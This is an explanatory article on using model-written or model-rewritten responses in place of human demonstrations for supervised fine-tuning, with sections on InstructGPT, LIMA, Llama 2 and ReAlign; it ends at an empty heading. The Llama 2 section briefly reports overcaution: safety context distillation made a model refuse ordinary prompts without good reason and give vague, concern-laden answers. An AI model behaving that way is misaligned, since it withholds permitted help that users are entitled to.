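# Replacing or rewriting human demonstrations with model-generated text in supervised fine-tuning

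## Human demonstrations and the variation between their authors

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the stage of training that teaches a language model that can continue any text to answer requests. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a response, and train the model to reproduce the responses. For early instruction-following models, people wrote these responses, which are called demonstrations. Many developers now have a language model write the responses or rewrite what people wrote. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 team found that answers sampled from its own model were often competitive with handwritten ones. The model that writes or rewrites the responses is called the generator, and the model being trained is called the target model. The same model can be both.

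Human demonstrations are often replaced or rewritten to make them more consistent. They come from many people, who differ in wording, layout, length and judgement, and a model that imitates them learns these differences too. Some are accidents of phrasing, while others reflect real disagreement about what a good answer is.

### The training step

An SFT example consists of a prompt x and a response y, which the software cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words) y1 to yn. At each position in the response the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token the author actually wrote. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is

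L = −[log p(y1 | x) + log p(y2 | x, y1) + … + log p(yn | x, y1, …, yn−1)]

The prompt also passes through the model, but training sets the loss on its tokens to zero (Xiao and Zhu, 2025, *Foundations of Large Language Models*), so the model learns to produce answers and not questions. The formula does not measure truth or usefulness. The loss on an answer token is −log p whether the token is part of a fact, part of a refusal or a comma.

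Perplexity is the same loss averaged over the tokens and turned back into a count:

Perplexity(y | x) = exp(L / n)

A perplexity of 40 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 40 equally likely tokens. Text with low perplexity resembles what the model would write. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits, and perplexity is 2 raised to the number of bits per token.

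### The contractors behind InstructGPT

InstructGPT, OpenAI's fine-tuned version of GPT-3, is the standard historical example. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts for the demonstration step, and OpenAI's customers submitted the other 1,430. Most demonstrations were short, but their lengths varied widely. They averaged 38 tokens on the contractors' prompts and 88 on the customers'. Half of those on the contractors' prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, while the longest had 2,048.

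OpenAI tried to keep its contractors' writing consistent. It screened applicants with a test that included writing responses to sensitive prompts, gave contractors detailed instructions, and took questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. However, the researchers changed the instructions during the project. They told contractors to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time when ranking model outputs. That figure is only indirect evidence of how much their demonstrations differed, and writing an answer presumably leaves more room for variation than choosing between two.

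Text written by many people carries traces of its individual authors. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three language-understanding datasets in which paid workers had written the examples. Models scored better when they received the worker's identity as an extra input, and they could recognise the most productive workers from the text. *SCAR* (2024), a method for selecting training data by style, starts from the observation that human chat responses vary more than GPT-3.5's in form and content. When asked about sorting algorithms, GPT-3.5 reliably suggested merge sort or quick sort, while some people suggested StoogeSort, which is very slow.

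### What a model learns from authors who disagree

Suppose that k authors share the work and each prompt goes to one of them at random. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, show that the distribution with the lowest expected loss is then the plain average of the authors' own distributions:

p(y | x) = [f1(y | x) + … + fk(y | x)] / k

The result assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit anything. Real fine-tuning has neither, but minimizing the loss still moves the model toward this average.

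Information theory puts a price on the disagreement. Write X for the prompt, Y for the response and A for its author, and let H stand for entropy, the average number of bits it takes to specify an outcome. Then

H(Y|X) = H(Y|X,A) + I(Y;A|X)

H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the response when only the prompt is known. The model receives only the prompt, so its average loss on new examples cannot be lower than H(Y|X). H(Y|X,A) is the uncertainty that remains when the author is also known, since the same person might phrase a response differently on another day. The conditional mutual information, I(Y;A|X), is the between-author variation, measured as the number of bits of information about the response that the author's identity adds to the prompt. It is zero only if all authors would give the same responses to each prompt with the same probabilities.

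Take two authors who each write half the demonstrations. One always opens with "Sure", the other with "Certainly". For anyone who knows the author, the opening holds no surprise; for the model it is a coin toss, and the loss on the first token cannot fall below 1 bit however long training runs. (On the training set itself a model can get under the floor, but only by memorising which prompt went with which opening.)

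In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) trained a network on some 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation from 74,003 users, with and without a learned vector that identified the speaker. Adding the vector lowered perplexity from 47.2 to 42.2, a reduction of about 0.16 bits per token. This is only an estimate of the between-author term, since it compares two imperfect models. Twitter users talking about their own lives also have more to differ about than contractors following the same instructions.

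The second example concerns judgement. Of the authors who might receive a certain borderline request, 60% would refuse and 40% would comply, and each group has its own fixed opening. At temperature 1, where the trained model samples from its probabilities unchanged, it refuses in about 60% of samples. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, it refuses every time. Each author had a settled answer, so the model's varying answers at temperature 1 don't match the behaviour of any one author.

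The result of greedy decoding also depends on wording. Suppose 60% of writers refuse, split evenly among three different openings, while the 40% who comply all begin with "Sure". Each refusal opening then has a probability of only 20%, so greedy decoding picks "Sure" and the model complies, even though most writers refused.

Refusals in released models vary from sample to sample. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each temperature, and had a language model acting as judge label each answer as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. At temperature 1, the label changed between runs on 12.6% to 23.6% of prompts, depending on the model. Under greedy decoding it still changed on 4.9% to 12.0%, which Larsen attributes to hardware floating-point effects and noise in the judge. Requests for copyrighted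 text, where the boundary of harm is unclear, were the least stable. Disagreement among the people who wrote the training data would produce such a pattern, but so could other causes, and Larsen did not trace the changes to their source.

### A mixture and not a blend

When some authors refuse a request and others comply, a model that averages their probabilities will sometimes refuse fully and sometimes comply fully, rather than give the same half-hearted compliance every time. Within one response the model usually stays on one side, because each new token depends on those before it. After "I can't help with that", nearly all the probability is on what refusers would write next. In effect, each author's weight in the average is multiplied by the probability that this author would have written the text so far.

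A model trained on many authors can become incoherent when the next words depend on who is writing and the text so far doesn't make that clear. Li and colleagues' Twitter model is an example. Asked where it lived, it answered Los Angeles; asked for the city, Madrid; asked for the country, England. It gave its age as 16 and then as 18. A real user could have given any one of these replies, but not all of them. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), a survey, attributes the problem to the training data, in which one message has many valid replies, and compares the effect to noise. A chat model fine-tuned on many authors runs the same risk on a smaller scale, for instance when a neutral opening paragraph could lead into either of two conflicting recommendations.

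Mixing authors can also be an advantage. If they make different mistakes, the model's most probable answer can be better than any one author's, because greedy decoding acts as a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues trained a chess model only on games between players rated at most 1000, and at a temperature close to zero it played at about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 showed no such gain, which they link to less diverse data. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of a set of invented facts and were wrong about the rest. A model trained on their combined writings answered over 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding, but only about 20% at temperature 1. The vote works because the errors are independent, so it would not correct a misconception that most authors shared.

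### LIMA: one style, made by hand

People can reduce the variation between authors themselves by editing. In the best-known attempt, *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples with diverse prompts and deliberately similar responses. They took 400 answers from Stack Exchange, excluding any that were very short or long, used the first person or referred to other answers. They also used 200 wikiHow articles, replacing the usual opening "This article" with "The following answer". Another 150 examples came from a Reddit writing forum and 50, lightly edited, from a collection of language tasks. They wrote the last 200 themselves in what they call a "uniform tone", often acknowledging the question before answering it.

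Human raters judged LIMA's responses equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the strongest model, in 43% of comparisons. The figure was 65% against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Zhou and colleagues used these results to argue for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, demonstrations mainly have to supply style, and a developer has good reason to make that style uniform.

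However, LIMA does not isolate the effect of uniformity. Zhou and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which their consistent answer format generally helped. In their closest controlled comparison, a smaller model scored half a point higher on a six-point scale after training on filtered Stack Exchange answers than on unfiltered ones, but the filter removed both weak and off-style answers. They also found that perplexity on held-out human answers rose during training while the quality of the model's answers improved. A close fit to human wording was evidently a poor guide to usefulness, so they chose their final model by hand.

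The superficial alignment hypothesis is still disputed, partly because its terms are vague. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls it "a dominant perspective". Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving through long fine-tuning, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning only changes format. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a measurable version based on the length of the shortest program that reaches a certain score on a task, given a pretrained model's weights. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained could take megabytes or gigabytes, and further training cut that length by orders of magnitude. On this account, fine-tuning adds little information but still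 makes a large practical difference.

### Handing the writing to one generator

Zhou and colleagues describe writing rich answers in one style as laborious and hard to scale. A language model does it with little labor, and more thoroughly than an editor could. If a single generator answers every prompt, A has only one possible value and I(Y;A|X) is exactly zero. The remaining variation is the generator's own, from sample to sample.

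Replacing the demonstrations with a generator's text removes the whole term, whatever variation it consisted of. In the examples above, the choice between "Sure" and "Certainly" accounted for 1 bit and the 60–40 split over refusing for 0.97 bits. Removing either lowers the loss by about the same amount, although the first is a difference in wording and the second is a disagreement about policy. If the generator refuses, the view of the 40% who would not refuse disappears from the training set without anyone having decided against it. Ouyang and colleagues had already cautioned that the average preference may be the wrong target where contractors disagree, for example on text that mostly affects a minority group. A generator supplies its own answer rather than that average.

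How much the final text reflects its human author depends on what the generator is given. In regeneration, the generator answers the prompt without being given the human response, and its answer replaces that response. In rewriting, it is given the human response and restates it. Reformatting is rewriting under written rules meant to change only layout and order. Self-rewriting is rewriting in which the target model is the generator. The table applies each method to an invented prompt, "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?"

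| Operation | What the generator sees | Response used for training |
|---|---|---|
| None (human demonstration) | No generator | blot it, don't rub!! then cold water + salt for an hour, wash as normal. never hot water, it sets the stain |
| Regeneration | The prompt | Mix dish soap with hydrogen peroxide, apply it to the stain, wait 30 minutes and rinse. |
| Rewriting | The prompt and the human response | Blot the stain without rubbing it. Soak the shirt in cold salted water for an hour, then wash it as usual. Avoid hot water, which sets the stain. |
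| Reformatting | The prompt, the human response and layout rules | (1) Blot it, don't rub. (2) Cold water + salt for an hour. (3) Wash as normal. Note: never hot water, it sets the stain. |
| Self-rewriting | The prompt and the human response; the generator is the target model | Sure! Start by gently blotting the stain, but don't rub it. Next, soak the shirt in cold water with salt for an hour and wash it as normal. Hot water will set the stain, so avoid it. |

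Only regeneration brings the between-author term to zero, but it also discarded the salt method and anything else the human author knew about wine stains. The other operations keep the author's advice, so a belief in boiling water would still affect the training set. Reformatting also keeps most of the author's wording. Self-rewriting puts the advice into phrases to which the target model already gives high probability, which lowers the response's perplexity for the model that will train on it.

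## Llama 2: model answers in place of vendor-written ones

Llama 2 is a family of language models that Meta released in 2023, in sizes of up to 70 billion parameters. Llama 2-Chat is the version fine-tuned for conversation. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that they first trained it on answers written by vendors' annotators, then stopped buying new ones and used answers sampled from the model for later training. They kept the human answers in the first stage of fine-tuning rather than replacing them prompt by prompt.

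### Fewer demonstrations, more closely checked

The Llama 2 team began with a public collection of instruction data, but found that much third-party material lacked diversity and quality, especially for dialogue. It set aside millions of these examples and ordered several thousand from vendors instead. The team reports that its results improved notably, but gives no figures, and compares this to LIMA's success with a small, clean dataset. It stopped collecting at 27,540 examples, about twice as many as OpenAI had used for InstructGPT.

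The annotators wrote both the prompt and the answer. Meta asked them for responses that were informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless, and told them to put harmlessness first when a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. OpenAI had told its demonstration writers to put helpfulness first, so careful annotators for the two companies could have answered the same borderline request in opposite ways.

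Meta also tried to narrow the differences between its writers. Candidates had to pass four tests covering grammar, reading comprehension, writing style, and how closely their judgments of sensitive topics and answer quality matched the researchers'. In the last test they answered at least six of 18 prompts, and the team graded each answer by hand. Content managers then reviewed the annotations. They rejected anything that needed major changes but could correct small faults in grammar, structure or style themselves, so some of the "handwritten" answers had already been edited.

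Even so, the choice of vendor or platform could markedly affect the resulting model's performance. Touvron and colleagues do not report how large the differences were or what caused them. The annotators also wrote the prompts, so one vendor's set might have worked better simply because its prompts were more varied.

### The comparison of 180 answers

To check the quality of the annotations, the researchers took 180 examples and compared each human answer with a sample from the fine-tuned model. To their surprise, the samples were "often competitive" with the human answers. They concluded that they could put more of their annotation effort into comparing model outputs.

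This is thin evidence for replacing human answers. Touvron and colleagues give no win rate or rating criteria, and they do not mention whether the people comparing the answers knew which ones the model had written. "Often competitive" could describe a model that wins half the time or a third of the time. Even a reported win rate would have been imprecise, since a rate of 50% over 180 comparisons has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. A sample this small can also miss rare failures. If the model gave a seriously wrong answer to one prompt in a hundred, there would be a 16% chance that none of the 180 samples showed it.

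The samples also came from a model that had learned from the same annotations. A good result is therefore weak evidence that Meta could have done without the human answers. It's unclear whether the 180 examples were part of the training set. If they were, the model had trained on each human answer twice, once in each of the two fine-tuning passes, and might have reproduced parts of those answers.

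Finally, an answer can be as good as a human one to read and still be worth less as training text. For a model that trains on its own samples, there is a simple reason. Write p(y | x) for the probability the model gives to response y, and ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters. If the model samples at temperature 1 and trains on everything it samples, the average step is

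Σ p(y | x) ∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ Σ p(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

where the sums run over all possible responses. The individual steps make the model drift at random, but on average they teach it nothing. For its own answers to improve it, someone or something has to select among them or change the conditions under which the model writes them. Meta did both.

The team made a similar observation about safety. The safe answers from an early version of the model were often more detailed than what the average annotator wrote, so after a few thousand safety demonstrations the team switched entirely to learning from comparisons. The team again reports no figures, and more detail is not always an improvement, especially in a refusal.

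### From writing answers to comparing them

In the new arrangement, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the model, chose the better one and rated how much better it was. Meta collected 1,418,091 such comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration.

The comparisons served to train reward models, which take a prompt and a response and return a single score, r(x, y). For a pair in which the annotator chose response yc over response yr, the loss is

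−log σ(r(x, yc) − r(x, yr) − m)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and m is a margin that grows with the strength of the annotator's preference. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, then used their scores to improve the chat model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

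The scores were noisy. On held-out comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with the annotator's choice 63.2% of the time and the safety model 64.5%. Agreement rose to 80.7% and 94.3% when the annotator rated one response significantly better. When the annotator saw almost no difference, it fell to about 55%, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling was Meta's main way of turning these scores into training text. For each prompt, the current model generated K answers, the reward model scored them, and the highest-scoring one became the "new gold standard". The team then fine-tuned the model on the selected answers much as it had on the human ones. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat. Up to the fourth, it used only rejection sampling. After that, it added Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which generates one answer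 per prompt and keeps updating the model as it goes.

Selecting the highest-scoring answers makes the model's own samples useful. If no scores tie, the best of K answers falls on average at the K/(K + 1) quantile of the model's reward distribution, so the best of ten falls around the 91st percentile. As expected, Touvron and colleagues found that the highest reward kept rising as they drew more samples, up to 100, while the median stayed the same.

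The method can only choose among answers the model already generates, so more samples will not help with a problem the model never solves. If 5% of its samples solve a problem and the reward model always ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, the top-ranked of 20 samples will be correct 64% of the time.

Rejection sampling also settles disagreements between the original authors. In the earlier example, the model refuses a borderline request in 60% of its samples. With ten samples per prompt, at least one complies in 99.4% of cases, and a reward model that always scores compliance higher will select a compliant answer for the training set. A reward model that favors refusal would nearly always select a refusal. The choice is therefore largely made by the people whose comparisons trained the reward model, and the original authors' 60–40 split hardly matters.

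Meta sampled candidate answers only from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat and trained the smaller versions on the selected ones too. The largest model therefore trained on answers from an earlier version of itself, while the smaller models trained on answers from a different, stronger model. Meta left the effects of this transfer for future work.

One side effect appeared in the third version, which had more trouble writing rhyming lines than its predecessors. At that point, each version learned only from samples of the version before it. The researchers treated the problem as forgetting, the loss of abilities that a model had before further training. They began to include the best samples from all earlier versions, which they say solved the problem, although they present no figures. A plausible explanation is that the filter kept the highest-scoring answers whether or not they rhymed,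 so rhyme could drop out of one version's selected samples and be missing from the next version's training text, but the team did not establish the cause.

### Safety context distillation

The second way to make a model's own answers useful is to have it write them under better instructions. In safety context distillation, Meta put a short text such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a prompt likely to elicit harmful output. It then removed the text from the prompt and trained the model on the resulting answer, so the model learns to behave as if the text were always there. The answer y to a prompt x comes from p(y | c, x), where c is the added text, and training raises p(y | x).

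Meta generated the instructions from templates, using adjectives such as "responsible", "respectful" and "wise". It also wrote more specific versions for each risk category, with an outline of how to answer. The outline for misinformation was to refute the false claim, add evidence and point to further reading. These specific instructions raised the safety scores more than the general ones did.

Touvron and colleagues give the example of a request for a silly guide to convince someone that the moon landing was faked. The model refused under both kinds of instruction. Some annotators might well have treated the request as a joke and written the guide, but here a template determined how the model handled every prompt in the category, and no writer judged each request individually.

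When the team applied the method to ordinary prompts, the model refused more of them without good reason. Even on adversarial prompts, the method sometimes turned a good answer into a vague one full of general concerns. The team therefore used it only on adversarial prompts and kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the original. Otherwise they kept the original, which the model had also written. Because the score measures only safety, an evasive answer could still pass.

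Meta used the same idea to teach the model to keep following an instruction throughout a conversation. The team added an instruction, such as to act as Napoleon, to every user message while generating the dialogue, then kept it only in the first message for training.

### The case against human writing

Touvron and colleagues end with a general argument for this change. Even skilled annotators write very differently, and a model trained on their answers learns from the worst as well as the best. Its performance is also "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". People probably differ less when they compare two answers than when they write one, and they can recognize an answer better than any they could write themselves.

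The first step is sound and consistent with the result that a model with enough data learns the average of its writers' distributions, including those of poor writers. To show that RLHF removes the poor answers, the team plots scores that shift upward from one version to the next. But if the scores come from Meta's own reward models, as the discussion implies, the shift mainly shows that training increased the reward it was optimizing for.

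The ceiling is less firm than the argument implies. Zhang and colleagues' chess model outplayed the people it had learned from, though errors of taste or judgement in prose may not cancel out as chess mistakes do. A chat model has also learned from far more text in pretraining than its annotators could write. Meta's own observations fit a softer ceiling. The model had been through only SFT when it produced the samples that competed with human answers, and apparently also when it wrote safety answers more detailed than the average annotator's. Yet the team attributes language models' superior writing fundamentally to RLHF.

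Meta measured how much people agree when comparing answers but reported no matching figure for how much their written answers differed, so its results can't establish that people agree more when comparing. Three people rated each pair of answers, and Meta calculated Gwet's AC2, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. For helpfulness, rated on a seven-point scale, AC2 ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, which indicates considerable disagreement. For safety ratings of Llama 2-Chat, it averaged 0.92, though it was lower for models that broke the safety rules more often.

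A model fine-tuned on a careless demonstration learns to imitate it, while a careless comparison shifts the reward model's scores only slightly, and a million others can outweigh it. But if most annotators consistently prefer one kind of answer and a minority prefers another, the reward model will tend to favor the kind the majority prefers, and rejection sampling will then leave few examples of the other kind in the training set.

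### Who writes the responses in 2026

More recent technical reports describe SFT data in which models write most or all of the responses. People still take part, but usually by providing prompts, criteria or checks. The table covers four reports from 2026: Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report*, ZTE's *NebulaExp-8B*, *K2-Horizon* from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*.

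| Report | Sources of SFT responses | Human contributions |
|---|---|---|
| *Solar Open Technical Report* | Selected reasoning examples, simulated tool use, successful answers from the model's own reinforcement learning | Manual inspection of the hardest examples |
| *NebulaExp-8B* | Two Qwen models, which answer every prompt afresh | Labels for types of task |
| *K2-Horizon* | Mainly DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 | Code changes that supply the tasks, approval of the filtering rules |
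| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Among others, older Beam versions and an open-weight model | User prompts, vendor-written tasks, grading criteria, some handwritten answers about the model's identity |

ZTE's *NebulaExp-8B* team had the problem closest to Meta's complaint about inconsistent writers, but its writers were models. It collected 3.84 million examples from public datasets, with answers from various language models, and found that the answers varied widely in tone, structure and quality. It then had two large Qwen models answer every prompt again "to unify the mixed language styles". Two generators leave at most 1 bit of between-author variation per response, and none if each writes for a separate training set. The team expected the unified style to make training steadier. Its general-purpose model averaged 60.99 on benchmarks after SFT, against 55.01 for Qwen's own version of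 the same base model. But the unified style was only one part of the recipe, and the team names the filtering of incorrect answers as the most important factor.

Upstage says it generated much of the training data for Solar Open, its Korean and English model, because Korean text is scarce, making up only 0.8% of indexed web content. The generated SFT data included about 339,000 simulated conversations and tasks in which the model uses software tools. The company also created answers to prompts that look dangerous but are harmless, following its own safety policy, though the *Solar Open Technical Report* does not specify whether people or a model drafted them.

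Reflection wanted Beam to answer factual questions when it could do so correctly and to admit ignorance when it could not. Human writers, however consistent, could look up the right answer but had no direct way of telling whether the model could produce it. The team therefore sampled an earlier version of Beam 16 times per question at each of six levels of reasoning effort, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. It took admissions of ignorance from questions where every attempt was either an admission or wrong, and most were admissions. It took correct answers from questions where every attempt was either correct or an admission, and most were correct. About two thirds of the resulting examples were admissions of ignorance.

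For questions about long documents, Reflection used a form of rejection sampling. Vendors wrote some of the tasks, and people wrote the grading criteria for them. An open-weight model wrote several answers to each task, and the team kept the best one if it scored highly enough. In 2023, by contrast, Meta had paid vendors for answers.

The K2 team, which trained six models with up to 375 billion parameters, worked with records of software agents completing long tasks. Some run to 512,000 tokens, far more than an annotator could reasonably write. In one method, the team took series of real code changes from public projects and asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to carry out the same tasks. The team blocked the usual ways of downloading the original developers' solutions, and trained on the model's own attempts instead of those solutions.

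*K2-Horizon* raises a concern like Meta's, but about a ceiling set by the generator: a recorded attempt is "at best as good as the teacher". The team's remedy resembles context distillation in that the generator works with helpful material that the target model will not see in the same form. For questions about a long document, for example, the generator reads only a few relevant passages, and the team then puts the full document in the training example. For coding and science tasks, a second model that can see the reference solution and hidden tests reviews the generator's work and hints at weak points without revealing the answer. The generator alone solved 54.1% of 168,990 tasks, and rerunning the failures with this adviser raised the total to 73.0%. Some of the gain may come from the second attempt itself, and the team cautions that the two figures do not compare success rates under equal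 conditions.

When developers reuse the same public data, they also train on responses from the same few sources. The K2 team converted 30 public datasets for its later training stages and accepted 16.6 million examples. By its listed counts, 93% of these came from 18 datasets in Nvidia's Nemotron family. *Motif 3* (2026) also built its SFT set primarily from Nemotron data. The style of those responses can therefore spread to models from several developers. The K2 team does filter out some traces of the models that wrote its data, such as answers that call the assistant Claude or ChatGPT.

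Beam's training data still includes handwritten responses to questions about the model's identity, alongside synthetic ones. Together they make up 0.48% of the examples and 0.01% of the tokens in the SFT mixture that Reflection used to teach values such as safety and helpfulness. Writing these responses by hand makes sense because an older model or another developer's model might give the wrong name.

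The choice of writer still matters when a long period of reinforcement learning follows SFT. Reflection estimated how a behavior spreads or disappears during that stage with the equation

dL/dt ≈ 2κηg π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of answers that show the behavior, L is its log-odds, log(π / (1 − π)), κη is a constant of the training recipe, and g is how much more reward the behavior earns than the alternatives. The behavior becomes more common if g is positive, becomes less common if g is negative, and stays about as common as it was after SFT if g is zero. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses such forecasts to design filters and reward changes against unwanted behaviors, including rigid answer templates and unnecessary formatting.

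## ReAlign: human demonstrations reformatted to written rules

ReAlign, introduced in *Reformatted Alignment* (2024) by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and several other institutions, keeps existing answers and has a language model reformat them. Llama 2's developers had instead dealt with uneven annotators by buying fewer answers from them. In ReAlign, people write down what a good answer should look like, and the model rewrites the answers to match. The researchers wanted to avoid both the cost of having people write new answers and the factual errors a model makes when it answers from its own knowledge.

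### From written format to rewritten answer

The researchers sorted requests into 46 types, such as email writing, code correction and fact verification, and wrote a format for each. To write the formats, they noted where GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard laid out answers badly and looked into what users preferred. The math puzzle format consists of a brief analysis, a list of solution steps, a list of explanations, and finally the result with a conclusion. The email format has nine points, including a clear subject line, a polite tone and a signature with the sender's job title.

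A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, fine-tuned on 1,395 labeled questions, then assigns each prompt a type. It classified 78% of 143 test questions correctly, so roughly one prompt in five may get the wrong format.

Five task types depend on outside knowledge: recommendations, how-to questions, open questions, fact verification and explanations. For these, the system sends the prompt to Google and keeps up to five snippets from the results.

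ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) receives the prompt, the original answer, the format and any snippets. It is instructed to check first whether the format suits the question, then copy the answer unchanged if it doesn't, or change the layout while keeping "the original meaning and information intact" if it does. ReAlign generates two versions and keeps the longer one.

The snippets don't fully fit that instruction, because they show ReAlign doing more than reformatting on knowledge questions. In one example, the prompt asks whether it is true that a robotic vacuum can clean both carpets and hard floors, and the original answer is "True." The new answer is a paragraph about navigation, cleaning schedules and the trouble these vacuums have with deep-cleaning carpets.

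Simple filters catch some failures. When a new answer fails a check, the original stays in the training set, which is known as fallback. This happens when the new answer is less than half as long as the original, because ChatGPT has probably returned only the sentences it changed. It also happens when only one of the two versions contains code, when the new answer to an exam question lacks the correct result, and when the classifier has labeled a prompt as planning but the prompt contains no planning-related word. The filters do not check facts outside exam questions.

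The researchers don't reformat stories and poems, because no standard layout fits them. They also don't reformat role-play, advice, summaries, translations and a few other types. Any differences between authors in these types remain in the training set.

### Results on human-written answers

Hugging Face's *No Robots* contains 10,000 prompts and demonstrations by skilled annotators. Of the datasets used to test ReAlign, it is the closest to the data that Meta and OpenAI bought. The researchers also used Open-Platypus, a set of science and logic questions that is about 90% human-written, and Alpaca, whose answers come from an OpenAI model. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B separately on the original and rewritten versions of each dataset, then evaluated the results with AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which both use a language model as a judge. AlpacaEval measures how often the judge model prefers the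 fine-tuned model's answer to a baseline answer. In MT-Bench, the judge model scores two-turn conversations out of 10.

| Training set | Answers changed | Mean length in tokens | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Robots | 15.9% | 212 → 212 | 44.25% → 48.13% | 5.48 → 5.62 |
| Open-Platypus | 28.5% | 225 → 207 | 55.71% → 58.20% | 5.94 → 5.88 |
| Alpaca | 29.9% | 66 → 72 | 46.08% → 49.19% | 4.86 → 5.27 |

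An answer counts as changed if the number of word edits exceeds a fifth of the longer version's length. By that measure, about 84% of the No Robots answers stayed much as written, because their type was exempt, ChatGPT judged the format unsuitable, a filter restored the original, or the edits were light. Most of the variation between writers presumably survived too, but the researchers did not measure it, so it is unclear from their results whether greater consistency caused the gains.

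The gains are small but fairly consistent. Training on the rewritten No Robots data raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 3.9 percentage points. This is not conclusive by itself, because a win rate near 45% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 points. But the win rate also rose on the other two datasets, and on all three when the researchers trained Mistral-7B, a smaller model. On MT-Bench, the improvement came mainly in the first turn. Second-turn scores fell in three of the six comparisons, and the researchers warn that rewriting only single-turn conversations could harm later turns.

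Forcing ChatGPT to apply the format to every eligible answer made most results worse. On Open-Platypus, a combined score from several judge-based benchmarks fell from 6.24 to 6.17, slightly below the 6.18 for the original answers. The average on two knowledge tests fell from 41.35 to 39.8, though a separate factuality score rose from 5.5 to 5.6. The researchers suggest that forced rewriting ignores what the user asked for, for example by giving a structured explanation to someone who wants a one-word answer.

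Removing the search results also brought the combined score back to 6.18, so reformatting without new information gave no measurable gain in chat quality on this dataset.

The researchers also varied how many rewritten answers they used in Alpaca. Using all of them, which replaced 29.9% of the answers in the set, raised the combined score by 0.27 points. Replacing only 5% of the answers, about 2,600, produced 67% of that gain, or about 0.18 points. The researchers take this as support for LIMA's view that a model needs little data to learn style, but the gains are small enough that noise could account for much of the pattern.

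Consistency also explains the result poorly. At 5%, only about one in six of the answers ChatGPT had rewritten appeared in the new format, and the rest kept the old one. A model that reproduced this mixture would use the new format on about one in six such prompts, too rarely to account for two thirds of the gain. Either the model learned to use the new format much more often than it appeared in the data, or the measurement was too coarse.

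### Math answers and the question of length

ReAlign's largest gains came on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with 7,500 training examples and about 1,000 test examples. Rewriting every training answer raised LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy from 46.77% to 56.63%. A program scores the test by comparing the last number in each response with the correct one, so bias in a judge model cannot affect the result.

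But the average training answer also grew from 131 to 328 tokens, and a model that writes out more steps often solves more problems, regardless of layout. To test this, the researchers had ChatGPT add step-by-step explanations to the original answers without imposing the full format. They also tried two variants of the format.

| GSM8K training answers | Mean length in tokens | LLaMA-2-13B accuracy | Mistral-7B accuracy |
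|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 131 | 46.77% | 61.25% |
| Original with explanations | 342 | 48.60% | 53.37% |
| ReAlign | 328 | 56.63% | 68.16% |
| ReAlign, words separate from calculations | Not reported | 55.57% | 62.09% |
| ReAlign, with markers around calculations | Not reported | 57.01% | 63.61% |

The explained answers were slightly longer than ReAlign's but helped LLaMA much less and made Mistral worse. *Reformatted Alignment* concludes that organization matters more than length. Length alone isn't enough, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layout. ChatGPT wrote each explanation for a finished solution. If the explanation followed the solution in the training text, as it does in the example in ChatGPT's instructions, the model learned to give an answer before writing the extra steps. ReAlign's format puts the steps before the result. ReAlign's better results could therefore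 come from the order of the reasoning, or from reasoning that ChatGPT added while more than doubling the length.

The researchers also argue that formats people find natural work best, because ReAlign's standard format beat both variants on Mistral. But on LLaMA the version with markers did slightly better, and all three were within 1.5 points of one another, about one standard error on a test of this size. The paper also gives two sets of figures for what appears to be the same Mistral experiment, with a gain of 4.9 points in one and 6.9 in the other, without explaining the difference.

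ReAlign also helped when the model was tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. For LLaMA trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, ReAlign raised accuracy on GSM8K from 14.48% to 25.17%. Part of that gain may come from the scoring, since a format that ends with the result makes the last number more likely to be the answer. On MATH's own test, accuracy rose by only one point, from 6.14% to 7.14%.

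### Better chat answers or a judge's taste

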